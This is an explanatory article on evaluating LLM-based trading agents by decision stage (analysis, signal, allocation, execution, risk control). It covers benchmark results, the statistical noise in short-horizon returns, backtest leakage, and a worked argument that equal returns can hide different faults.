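# Process-level evaluation of trading agents: finding the decision stage that failed

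## How a trading agent makes a decision and how it is usually graded

A trading agent is a program that manages a portfolio on its own by reading about the market, deciding what to hold and placing orders. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) makes some or all of those decisions. Researchers usually grade a trading agent by its terminal return, a single number for the portfolio's gain or loss over the whole evaluation period. Process-level evaluation grades the separate decisions instead, to show which part of a losing agent needs work.

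On its own, a language model only returns text in reply to text. The software around it makes it an agent by feeding it fresh data, giving it tools such as a price lookup or an order form, storing what it did yesterday and running it again today. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, defines AI agents in its yearly report as systems or programs "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user". The law firm Debevoise summarises the report in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

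### One decision round

A decision round is one pass from reading information to placing or declining trades. Its five stages are analysis, signal, allocation, execution and risk control. Suppose an agent runs a $100,000 portfolio with $10,000 in one chipmaker's shares, and begins its round before the market opens.

In the analysis stage, the agent reads prices, news, company accounts, its current holdings and perhaps notes from earlier rounds. It then passes an assessment to the next stage, usually in words. For example, the agent reads that two of a chipmaker's large customers have cut their orders, and writes that the chipmaker's sales will probably disappoint.

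The signal stage turns this reading into a judgement about each asset, such as buy, sell or hold, in a form that a program can use, often with a confidence score. For the chipmaker, the signal is "sell", with confidence 0.7. This gives the direction of the trade but not yet its size.

The allocation stage takes the signals for all the assets, along with the holdings and cash, and outputs a target weight for each asset, which is the share of the portfolio it should have. The agent decides to cut the chipmaker from 10% to 4% of the portfolio.

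The execution stage turns target weights into orders. Going from 10% to 4% means selling $6,000 of stock, or 40 shares at $150 each. The order may also have a price limit and an expiry time, and the market may fill it completely, partly or not at all. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against evaluations that treat target weights as trades, because they assume there are no delays, costs or unfilled orders. Of the 80 trading systems it covers, only 47 came with a description of how and when decisions became trades.

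Before an order goes out, risk control checks it against fixed limits, such as no stock above 10% of the portfolio, and can shrink or block it. After the order is executed, risk control monitors the account and can force a sale if losses grow too large. Its observations become part of the next round's input. Designers often use ordinary code for this stage instead of the language model. *OpenPM* (2026), a portfolio benchmark with its own reference agent, uses a rule-based check to force every proposed portfolio to meet its constraints, on the ground that the model alone can't guarantee a feasible one.

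An agent may pass the output of one stage directly to the next. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of memory in portfolio agents, prints the prompts of an agent that calls the model three times per round, first to interpret the market, then to produce signals and finally to set weights. Each call returns a structured data object, which is included in the input to the next call, so a mistake in the market interpretation becomes part of the input to the signals stage. The names of the stages vary between papers (*PortBench* (2026), for instance, begins with "market interpretation" and ends with "risk monitoring"), but the sequence is much the same.

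### One agent or a team

A single agent can do all of this in one stretch of reasoning, going from a news item to an order without a separate document showing where analysis ended and allocation began. Other designers split the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and often its own data.

*Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes a team of agents modelled on an investment firm. Analyst agents give each stock an attractiveness score from 0 to 100, with written reasons. The scores and reports are adjusted as they move up a hierarchy to a portfolio-manager agent, which combines them with a view of the wider economy and sets final scores for the hundred large Japanese companies in the TOPIX 100 index. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller team. One agent reads company news and another reads economic data. Both report to a coordinator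 that sets the stock weights and the cash reserve, and fixed rules execute the trades.

Teams of agents produce more written material between stages, which helps in locating a fault. They also add hand-overs, and a manager agent can lose important details when it condenses several reports into one decision.

### The measures

A handful of financial terms recur in every evaluation of these agents. The examples in the table are invented.

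| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Change in value divided by starting value | $100,000 becomes $102,500: 2.5% |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate (what safe government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of returns | Average 10% a year, risk-free rate 2%, standard deviation 16%: (10 − 2) / 16 = 0.5 |
| Drawdown | Fall from the highest value so far; the maximum drawdown is the deepest such fall | A high of $120,000, then $90,000: 25% |
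| Backtest | Trading on recorded past prices | The agent "buys" at a March price of $50 and "sells" at June's $55: 10%, and no order ever left the computer |
| Paper trading | Trading on current prices with imaginary money | A pretend $10,000 buys 100 shares at today's $100; at $101 tomorrow the pretend profit is $100 |
| Live trading | Real orders with real money | The same 100 shares cost $10,020, because the price moved to $100.20 before the order arrived |
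| Passive benchmark | The return of a portfolio that nobody touches after the first day | $5,000 in each of 20 stocks ends at $100,400: 0.4%, so an agent with 2.5% is 2.1 points ahead |

Some benchmarks replace the Sharpe ratio with the Sortino ratio, which divides by the variation of losses only, so large gains do not count as risk.

Backtesting language models is especially difficult because they may have been trained on text about the test period. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *STOCKBENCH* that GPT-5, with search turned off, could correctly describe how Apple's shares had moved in 2021. An agent can appear to predict price movements that it actually remembers from training, so benchmark designers prefer to use recent months or current prices.

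Paper trading avoids the problem, but its returns can still be misread. The paper-trading account run by Jia and colleagues returned 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The account also had a larger maximum drawdown than the fund. But it ran on deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules used in place of the language model. Jia and colleagues compared the versions with language models separately, by replaying the period afterwards. The 34.5% therefore measures the performance of the portfolio machinery, which a reader couldn't tell from the return alone.

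Live trading by agents is no longer rare. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a system in which agents traded for 21 days in early 2026, using 3,505 accounts that users had funded with their own cryptocurrency. It also covers a successor system, in which most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money.

### Ranking by return

Evaluators usually give several agents the same starting money, market and dates, then rank them by how much money they have at the end, reporting one or two risk measures alongside the return. Three benchmarks from 2025 illustrate this method. The models they tested are now well behind the best, but this way of grading is still common.

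StockBench (Chen et al.) gave each model $100,000 to trade 20 large stocks from the Dow Jones index over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Every morning the agent reviewed all the stocks and recent news about them, picked some for a closer look at their finances, and chose to increase, decrease or hold each position. The software converted the agent's dollar targets into shares at the opening price and sent the decision back for revision if there wasn't enough cash. StockBench ran each model three times and ranked the models on a combination of average return, maximum drawdown and Sortino ratio. Kimi-K2 came first with a return of 1.9%. A version of Qwen3 had the highest return, 2.5%, but came fourth.

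The passive benchmark, equal amounts of all 20 stocks, returned 0.4%. According to the paper's abstract, most models struggle to beat it, but in the results table 11 of the 13 models rank above it on the combined score, and 8 beat it on return alone. Chen and colleagues also counted two faults that belong to particular steps, namely wrong arithmetic in computing share quantities and output in the wrong format. Models that reason at length made fewer arithmetic errors but more format errors. Neither count enters the ranking directly.

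*AI-TRADER* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to the agent. It gave six models their holdings, current prices and five tools (price lookup, web search, news, arithmetic and trading), and they had to find all other information themselves. The agents traded American and Chinese stocks from 1 October to 7 November 2025 and cryptocurrencies for two weeks in November. The paper compares their return, Sortino ratio, volatility (how widely returns vary) and maximum drawdown with those of a market index or index fund. MiniMax-M2 returned 9.56% on American stocks, compared with 1.87% for the index fund. No model beat the Chinese index, and only DeepSeek-v3.1 lost less than the cryptocurrency index. These trading records are short and have other statistical weaknesses.

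Both benchmarks hold the agent's design fixed and change the model. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, varied both. Their arena ran four agent designs, one single agent and three more elaborate ones, on five models each, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies through August and September 2025. Prices and news were current, while the portfolios were simulated, so in the terms of the table above this is paper trading even though the title has the word "live" in it. Once a day the agent chose to buy, sell or hold. The return for the day was

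r = w × (P_today − P_yesterday) / P_yesterday,

where P is the price and w is 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold. If Tesla rises 2%, a buy earns 2%, a sell loses 2% and a hold earns nothing. (The last case is odd, since the authors describe a hold as keeping the current position.) There is no room in the formula for how much the agent bought or for what the trade cost. The arena therefore measures the direction of the signal, whatever allocation and execution the agent might have been capable of.

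The best agent on Tesla, a single agent running on GPT-4.1, returned 40.83%, less than the 46.88% from holding the share, but its Sharpe ratio was slightly better (6.47 against 6.00). HedgeFundAgent, a team in which sixteen specialist agents report to two managers, lost 29.15% on Tesla and gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ether with each of the five models. Its volatility and drawdown were also identical to the second decimal, so the team almost certainly made the same trades whichever model it ran on. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the team's hierarchy, which they say evens out differences between models. That may be right, but the returns would also be identical if the managers ignored the specialists or if a risk rule overrode all the agents.

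### Which stages the agents cover

A low return is hard to attribute to a stage that the agent barely has, and many agents lack one or two stages. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 20 trading systems by whether each treats a given stage as a core function, handles it partly or leaves it out. Its first category, factor mining, is the search for variables that predict returns, such as a company's recent price trend, and is narrower than analysis. The other four categories match stages of the decision round.

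| Stage in the survey | Core | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor mining | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Signal discovery | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Portfolio construction (allocation) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Order execution | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Risk management | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Every system produces signals, but only two treat all five functions as core. Evidence on execution is especially thin, since most of it comes from backtests, replays and dry runs, where filling an order costs little or nothing. Risk control is more common, but Xia and colleagues observe that researchers seldom test it in isolation, so its contribution to a result is rarely known. The 20 systems are a selection, so the proportions may differ in the wider field. Still, when two of these agents have different returns, they may differ in which decisions they made at all, as well as in how good those decisions were.

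### The trace

Agents produce much more evidence than just a return. The trace, which is the stored record of a round, contains the inputs, the stated reasoning, the tool calls, the orders and the changes in the account. For the chipmaker, it would contain the news item about the two customers, the sentence predicting disappointing sales, the signal with its 0.7, the target of 4%, the order for 40 shares and the cash received.

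These entries are not equally reliable, because the model writes the reasoning while the trading software records the orders and balances. Xia and colleagues argue that positions, open orders and balances should be stored where the model can read but not change them, because a model that keeps these figures in its own running text may forget or invent them. Even a complete trace can be hard to follow. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the regulator's 2026 report, warns that multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes difficult to trace or explain. Some developers have begun to build tools for tracing decisions. *NextFund* (2026) presents a platform on which a user who notices two portfolios diverging can open the decisions behind each.

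Fan and colleagues used their logs to explain two days of trading by DeepSeek-v3.1. On 10 October 2025, the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3% after a threat of new American tariffs on Chinese goods. The agent found the news, cut technology stocks from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%, bought shares in PepsiCo and an electricity company, and kept 17.3% in cash. On 24 October, Chinese stocks rose strongly, but the agent had moved into banks and energy and missed most of the gain. Fan and colleagues traced that move to a single news report, which the agent had accepted without looking for a second source.

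They attribute the October miss to a failure of analysis. But they knew how the day had ended before they opened the log, and the same entries would also support blaming allocation, since an agent can take a cautious view and still keep a larger stake in a possible rally. Fixing the analysis would mean adding a check on news sources, while fixing the allocation would mean changing how the agent sizes its positions. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about agents that learn from their own past trades, where noisy returns may hide which decision caused a gain or a loss. A developer with a losing agent has to decide from the return and the trace which of the five stages to repair.

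## How much a portfolio return says about the quality of decisions

Before repairing a losing agent, a developer has to know whether it makes bad decisions or is just unlucky. Both sound and careless decisions can make or lose money, because prices respond to events that nobody could have foreseen. It takes a long time for this luck to average out.

### Sampling error

Suppose an agent earns an average of 16% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 16%. Its true Sharpe ratio is 1, roughly what the American stock market achieved in the 2010s. Over 30 days, its expected gain is 1.3% and the standard deviation is 4.6%, because the expected gain grows in proportion to time while the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. A second agent with the same volatility trades at random and has an expected gain of zero. If the two portfolios move independently, the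 skilled agent finishes the month ahead of the random one only 58% of the time.

A Sharpe ratio computed from a trading record is an estimate of the true one. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the distribution of this estimate under several assumptions about returns. In the simplest case, with n independent returns and a true ratio of ζ per period, its standard error (the typical size of the miss) is about

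√((1 + ζ²/2) / n).

An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to a daily ζ of only 0.06, so the ζ² term has little effect. T years of data contain 252T daily returns, so the standard error of the daily ratio is roughly 1/√(252T). Annualising multiplies this by √252, giving a standard error of roughly 1/√T.

Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck.

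| Length of record | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | True Sharpe ratio that gives an average t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 calendar days | 3.5 | 7 |
| 82 trading days (StockBench) | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years for its expected t-statistic to reach 2, and an agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. After four years, the first agent has only an even chance of exceeding 2, and it would need about eight years for an 80% chance. Measuring returns every hour doesn't shorten these times, because the Sharpe ratio per return shrinks as the number of returns grows.

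Real records have errors of about this size. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* computes a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the Sharpe ratio of the American stock market, using ten years of data from 2011 to 2020.

The formula also assumes that one day's return is unrelated to the next. When returns are correlated over time, the usual way of annualising the Sharpe ratio is wrong. Lo found that it can overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for the correlation greatly changed the funds' ranking.

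Ranking two agents requires an estimate of the difference between their Sharpe ratios. If their returns have a correlation of ρ over T years, the standard error of that difference is about √(2(1 − ρ)/T), so agents that hold much the same stocks are easier to compare than agents that hold different ones. In the arena run by Qian and colleagues, the best Tesla agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months, compared with 6.00 for holding the share. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 1.1, more than twice the difference. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists reporting an estimate without its statistical significance first among five recurring mistakes.

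### Repeated runs of the same agent

The agent is also a source of randomness. A language model picks each word according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. Even at temperature 0, where the output should in principle be the same every time, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change a word, which can change a trade.

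*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's returns vary when it trades the same period repeatedly. Six models traded Bitcoin through 2025, choosing once a day to buy, hold or sell based on the last 30 days of prices and some standard indicators. Each model traded the year five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7, with nothing else changed. At temperature 0, any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro agreed on fewer than half of their actions. One run lost nearly 50%, while others came close to breaking even. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with 88% agreement between runs, but its returns ranged from about −20% to +5%.

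The set-up probably exaggerates the spread in returns between runs. Every "buy" invested all the money and every "sell" sold every share, so a single different word could move the whole portfolio. An agent that shifts the weights of 20 stocks by a few percentage points at a time would presumably vary less. Still, running each agent once in a benchmark isn't enough to tell a better model from a luckier run.

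Averaging several runs reduces this noise but leaves the market's untouched, since every run lives through the same prices. If s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio between runs and k is the number of runs, the variance of the average is roughly

1/T + s²/k.

Adding more runs shrinks only the second term, so a 30-day test that ran each agent a thousand times would still have a standard error of about 3.5.

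Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having the model write a trading strategy as code, which a backtest executes the same way every time. The results are much more repeatable. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed each model's average Sharpe ratio by less than 0.01. But writing a strategy once is a different skill from making decisions every morning, as the agents described so far do. A model that writes good rules may still misread the news on a given day. The backtest also covers 2021 to 2025, so the models' training data may include evidence of which kinds of rule worked in that period.

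### Leaked prices, missing costs and narrow samples

The errors described so far are as likely to raise an agent's return as to lower it. Other errors nearly always inflate the return, and a longer record does not average them out.

One is leaked information, such as GPT-5's memory of how Apple's shares moved in 2021. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls historical backtests of language models unreliable for this reason. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the effect by running five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, in two half-year periods. The Nasdaq-100 index rose 13.8% in the first period, in 2021, and 13.4% in the second, in 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

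On its own, that comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A Sharpe ratio from half a year has a standard error of 1.4, and the five agents shared one model and one market, so their declines are not five independent pieces of evidence. Two further tests in the paper are more direct. Li and colleagues asked three models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, and average accuracy ranged from 85% on exact prices to 93% on how a stock had reacted to news. They also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with a random series, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some of those alterations may not have warranted a different prediction, but an agent that analyses prices should usually predict differently when they are replaced with random ones.

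Statistical corrections don't catch leakage. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) deliberately built a strategy that used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed both the Deflated Sharpe test, which adjusts for the number of strategies tried, and a test for overfitting to past data. Such tests estimate whether luck could explain a result, and this result came from access to future prices.

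Leaving out trading costs is a second source of bias. An agent that sells a fifth of its holdings every day and buys other stocks with the proceeds trades 40% of its portfolio daily. At a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, it loses about 10% of its value a year. A backtest that omits these costs overstates the agent's return, and the excess can be mistaken for skill. Some backtests can also inflate returns by letting an agent read the day's closing price and then trade at that price, although the market has closed by then.

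*Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) checked how clearly 30 studies of trading with language models reported their test assumptions. It gave full marks on an item only if an informed reader could reconstruct the assumptions. The studies generally described the agent's design more clearly than the test conditions. Two agents with the same reported return may therefore have been tested under quite different conditions, one with costs and delays and the other without.

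Researchers also choose which stocks and months to test. A sample of a few famous companies over a few months will tend to include firms that did well, since firms that failed rarely become famous. Timing strategies built on language models lose much of the advantage they showed in narrower tests when they are run over two decades and more than a hundred stocks. They take too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones, and a single good quarter would not reveal either problem.

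Reporting only the best of many attempts makes a return even weaker evidence of skill. If 20 agents with no skill traded independently for 30 days, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would average about 6.5. Gençay criticises much of the research on strategy discovery for generating many candidates and reporting the winner without correcting for the search.

### Process scores and returns over the same month

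Process scores might be less noisy than returns, because an evaluator can grade every decision without waiting to see how prices move. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, compared process and outcome measures on the same agents. Five models paper-traded six cryptocurrencies and seventeen American stocks from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each account started with $10,000, ran one decision round every four hours and was not reset during the trial.

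Each model ran in five configurations in the same market. The base agent had ten fixed tools. Each of the other four configurations added one mechanism to it: a searchable catalogue of 305 tools, a memory that lasted between rounds, a ranked set of trading rules, or a team of specialist agents under a manager.

For each added mechanism, Zhao and colleagues computed a process score between 0 and 1:

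- The tool score combines a judge model's ratings of the trace with counts of useful search results and valid calls.
- The memory score comes from three judge models, which rated whether the agent consulted its memory at sensible moments and then used what it found.
- The rule score multiplies the share of rounds that broke no hard rule by the average share of softer preferences that the trades satisfied.
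- The team score measures how many kinds of specialist the manager consulted and how much of their evidence it cited.

The table gives each account's return, followed by its process score where there is one.

| Model | Base | Tools | Memory | Rules | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.73% / 0.894 | 1.99% / 0.762 | 5.74% / 0.634 | 5.90% / 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 7.09% / 0.789 | 1.78% / 0.680 | 5.77% / 0.847 | 3.60% / 0.806 |
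| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.46% | – | 2.14% / 0.497 | 3.50% / 0.872 | 6.03% / 0.738 |
| Grok-4.20 | −2.07% | 7.79% / 0.760 | 0.84% / 0.855 | 3.09% / 0.751 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.55% / 0.864 | 0.33% / 0.742 | 4.42% / 0.612 | 2.44% / 0.516 |

With the tool catalogue, Grok-4.20 had the highest return but the lowest tool score. With memory, Gemini had the highest return but the lowest memory score. No model came first on both measures in any of the four configurations.

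Zhao and colleagues then measured how stable the two rankings were. Each day they ranked the models by cumulative return and by cumulative process score, and counted a reversal whenever two models swapped places.

| Configuration | Comparisons | Reversals by return | Reversals by process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 180 | 21 | 0 |
| Memory | 280 | 19 | 5 |
| Rules | 300 | 19 | 8 |
| Team | 180 | 29 | 2 |

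The process scores are running averages, but averaging alone can't explain why they look steady, because dividing two running totals by the same number of days doesn't change which is larger.

A rough calculation shows what chance would produce. Suppose the daily difference between two models is random and equally likely to favour either. The probability that they swap places between day t and day t + 1 is then arctan(1/√t)/π, which is 25% after the first day and about 6% after the thirtieth. Added up over all the pairs and days in the table, this gives about 87 reversals. The return rankings reversed 88 times and the process rankings 15 times. The returns therefore behaved much as they would have if no model were better than another, while the process scores picked up differences that lasted all month. (The models may well differ in skill. A month is simply too short for such a difference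 to reduce the number of reversals by much.)

One month of trading is enough to measure rule-following usefully, because it is checked every round, but it is almost no use for comparing returns. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had returns within 0.03 percentage points of each other, but GPT-5.4 obeyed every hard rule in 68% of its rounds and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 88%. With about 180 rounds each, that gap is more than four standard errors wide, though the true margin is smaller because an oversized position can break the same rule for several rounds in a row.

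### What the separate scores located

The tool accounts had two distinct weaknesses. To use the catalogue, an agent describes what it needs, receives a list of tools, and then calls one with the right inputs. Zhao and colleagues scored how relevant the listed tools were and, separately, what share of calls were valid and returned something useful.

| Model | Relevance of tools found | Valid calls |
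|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.805 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 0.978 |

Qwen3-Max found the least relevant tools but almost always called them correctly. Grok-4.20 found more relevant ones but wasted a third of its calls. Grok-4.20's developer might start by checking inputs before each call, which would help Qwen3-Max little.

Storing memories and using them were also separate skills. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times in the month but stored only one entry, a rule against buying Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high. Gemini stored 93 entries, which the judges rated highly, but had the lowest score for using them. Grok-4.20 stored 12 entries of lower quality but used them best.

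All five accounts with memory had smaller average losses in their worst hours than accounts running the same model without memory, although three of the five also earned less. Better judgement could explain the smaller losses, but so could smaller positions. The DeepSeek account with memory never fell more than 0.13% below its high, which suggests it had little money at risk.

The most common serious breach in the rules accounts was exceeding a 15% limit on any single asset. GPT-5.4 did this 31 times per hundred decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Their traces usually included the rule but added up the existing position, the new order and the price movement incorrectly. This is an allocation-stage error that a few lines of ordinary code could prevent.

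The team results show why a return alone can't establish which mechanism produced it. GPT-5.4 earned 2.45 percentage points more as a team than in its base configuration, but its manager consulted almost nobody except the trading specialist, so collaboration is unlikely to explain the gain. Each combination of model and configuration also had only one account, so differences of this size could come from run-to-run variation.

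Zhao and colleagues left out two accounts, which appear as dashes in the table of returns. In one, the simulator was slow to update positions, so Gemini treated its orders as failed and repeated them. In the other, Grok-4.20 produced huge batches of nearly identical tool calls, including 1,363 in a single response, and never completed the trading protocol. The slow updates were a fault in the test, but Grok-4.20's failure was at least partly its own, so excluding that account may overstate the model's performance.

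### Stability and validity

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking the agents by average message length would probably produce few reversals too. The daily counts also overlap heavily, since the figures for 10 May include nearly everything in those for 9 May. In addition, a systematic error in a score would persist from one day to the next.

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers weighted the parts of the score. Judge ratings make up 55% of the tool score, and on those alone Qwen3-Max ranks first (0.855 against 0.837 for GPT-5.4). GPT-5.4 leads only when the relevance and validity counts are included. A tenth of the score rewards agents for not inventing tools, but no agent invented any, so this part doesn't affect the ranking. It is also uncertain whether judge models grade traces correctly.

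A month of returns is too noisy to measure skill well, so checking whether agents with higher process scores earned more that month can't establish whether the scores are a good measure. Grok-4.20 had the best return and the worst tool score, which could mean that the tool score misses something important or that Grok-4.20 had a lucky month.

### Longer records and repeated runs

Testing for longer and repeating each test would both help. Repeated runs average out most of the agent's own randomness. They require more computing, but five or ten runs are practical for many benchmarks. They don't reduce the randomness that comes from the market, which only more independent data can address.

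Telling skill from luck by portfolio return takes years. Even an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of returns, and developers will have replaced the model long before then. Trading several markets at once shortens the wait only somewhat, because markets often rise and fall together. Subtracting the part of the return that comes from broad market movements also reduces the noise, but what remains may still take years to measure.

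Backtests can use decades of prices immediately, but the model may have memorized them in training. Testing only on dates after the model's training ended avoids that problem but excludes most of the data. For a new model, at most a few months remain, so the standard error is back above 1.

Longer tests and repeated runs also don't correct for trading costs that the test leaves out. An evaluator can easily include these costs by charging realistic fees and filling orders at prices the agent could have obtained.

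A long, honest trading record would be useful, especially to an investor who only needs to know whether to trust an agent with money. A developer needs feedback sooner and needs to know which decision stage failed. Sixteen years of live trading with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would be reasonable evidence that an agent has some skill, but the ratio would still combine the effects of its analysis, signals, allocation, execution and risk control.

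## Why the same return can come from different failures

If a developer could remove all the noise and know an agent's expected return exactly, they would know how bad the agent is but not which stage to repair, because mistakes at different stages can lead to the same return.

### The argument in four steps

1. Diagnosing a losing agent means choosing which repair to make.
2. Faults at different decision stages need different repairs.
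3. Faults at different decision stages can produce the same return.
4. Therefore, the return alone can't show which repair to make.

Any rule that selects repairs based only on returns must select the same repair for two agents with equal returns. If the agents need different repairs, the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

The first premise is partly a matter of definition. People also study losses for other reasons, such as explaining them to a client, but a developer wants to know what to change. The second is usually true because the stages are separate components. A better news source won't fix an order form that mixes up two stocks. The third needs an example.

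### Four agents and two stocks

Stock A gains 10% over a test period and stock B loses 10%. The companies' filings, read correctly, favour A. Risk control allows at most 60% of the portfolio in A and 20% in B, and the rest stays in cash, which earns nothing. A sound agent puts 60% in A and earns 0.6 × 10% = 6%.

Agent 1 misreads the filings and proposes a 60% position in B. Risk control cuts it to 20%, and the agent loses 0.2 × 10% = 2%.

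Agent 2 reads the filings correctly, but its allocation stage assigns the 60% to B by mistake. Risk control again cuts this to 20%, so Agent 2 has the same holdings as Agent 1 and loses the same 2%.

Agent 3 correctly puts 60% of its portfolio in A. Early in the period, A dips by 3.33% before rising, and a faulty risk rule sells the whole position at the bottom of the dip. The agent loses 0.6 × 3.33% = 2% and holds cash while A recovers.

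Agent 4 misreads the filings and chooses a 60% position in B, but its execution stage puts A's ticker (the short code that identifies a stock) on the order. Risk control checks the order against A's limit and approves it. The agent earns 6%.

| Agent | Stage at fault | Position | Return | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | 60% A | +6% | None |
| 1 | Analysis | 20% B | −2% | Improve how it reads filings |
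| 2 | Allocation | 20% B | −2% | Correct how it assigns weights |
| 3 | Risk control | 60% A, then cash | −2% | Change the selling rule |
| 4 | Analysis and execution | 60% A | +6% | Improve its reading and fix the tickers |

Three agents lost 2% and each needs a different repair, while the agent with the most faults did as well as the sound one. The return also doesn't show which stages worked. Agents 1 and 2 each made a serious mistake and would have lost 6% without the 20% limit.

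Information disappears at two points here. Different mistakes can lead to the same holdings, and different holdings can lead to the same return. With 20 stocks, for example, a portfolio consists of 20 weights, and knowing its return gives only one equation:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀r₂₀ = r.

That leaves 19 weights free to vary. A record of daily holdings would distinguish Agent 3 from the other two losing agents, but it would be identical for Agents 1 and 2. To tell those two apart, the developer has to see what each concluded from the filings.

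Real agents rarely earn exactly the same return, but the argument only requires returns close enough for noise to hide the difference. The 30-day return of the agent in the earlier calculation had a standard deviation of 4.6%. Over that period, a fault that lowers the return by 1.5% is practically indistinguishable from one that lowers it by 2%.

### Why a longer record may not help

Luck averages out over a long enough record. Uncertainty between two faults may not. Let F₁ and F₂ be two possible faults and r the whole record of returns. By Bayes' rule,

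P(F₁ | r) / P(F₂ | r) = [P(F₁) / P(F₂)] × [P(r | F₁) / P(r | F₂)].

If two faults always lead to the same holdings, every possible return record is equally likely under either one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even ten years of returns don't change the odds between the two faults. A developer who knows that most losing agents fail at analysis should still look there first, but that knowledge comes from experience with other agents.

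Over time, many pairs of faults would produce different patterns of returns. Agent 3's selling rule would do badly in markets that dip and recover and might do well in markets that keep falling, while Agent 1 would do badly whenever filings were hard to read. A developer with separate returns for many periods could compare them with what happened in each period and begin to tell these faults apart, but a single terminal return wouldn't allow this comparison.

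### A year of trading with real money

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, investigated a loss in their own trading account. Their system, QuantPits, selects Chinese stocks from a group based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. Humans set the software development tasks, and language-model agents wrote most of the code changes. The system recommended trades roughly once a week, and a person placed the orders, replacing stocks that couldn't be bought that morning with others from a list of alternates. QuantPits was therefore less autonomous than the trading agents described so far, but its operators also had to trace a loss back through several stages.

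Over the 241 trading days to 30 September 2026, the account gained 11.1% while the index fell 6.1%. Liu and Chen estimated the account's alpha, the return that market movements don't explain, at 14.5% a year. The p-value was 0.28, so the 17-point lead over the index could easily be luck. Results varied greatly within the year.

| Period | Account | Index |
|---|---|---|
| October to February | +13.2% | +1.5% |
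| March to June | −14.8% | +5.7% |
| July to September | +15.2% | −12.5% |

Liu and Chen couldn't establish that the model failed when market conditions changed in the spring and recovered in the summer, because the system may not have used the same model throughout. Their code history and notes record seven changes between 10 March and 28 June, including changes to how the system loaded predictions, combined models and scaled scores. The dates show when someone recorded each change, which may differ from when it took effect. No complete record links each recommendation to the software version that produced it.

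One narrower explanation was that the recommendations were poor. In April and June, the median recommended stock did about two percentage points worse over ten trading days than an equal-weighted portfolio of the eligible stocks. In May, the median recommended stock lost money over ten days but did slightly better than that portfolio, so a loss wasn't always a sign of bad selection.

Another possibility was that the account held types of stock that did badly that spring. Adjusting for the stocks' liquidity, recent price trend and volatility changed the estimated alpha for March to June from −58% a year to −25%, with a confidence interval from −67% to +16%. This is compatible with an unlucky choice of stock types, a bad model or both.

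Stocks that weren't in the portfolio at the end of May contributed 5.1 points of June's 9.2% loss. Stocks bought in May, which had seemed an obvious cause, contributed only 2.8 points. Liu and Chen couldn't simply blame excessive trading either, because the effect of stopping depended on the date. If they had stopped trading on 2 March, the account would have lost 16.7% by the end of June, slightly more than the 15.5% it actually lost from that date. Stopping on 1 April would have reduced the loss from 12.0% to 7.3%.

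Finally, they simulated 5,000 portfolios that picked stocks at random under roughly similar rules. Only 5.4% did as badly as the real account in June, and only 1.0% did as well over the full year. An evaluator would therefore suspect a broken system from the June return alone and a skilful one from the full-year return.

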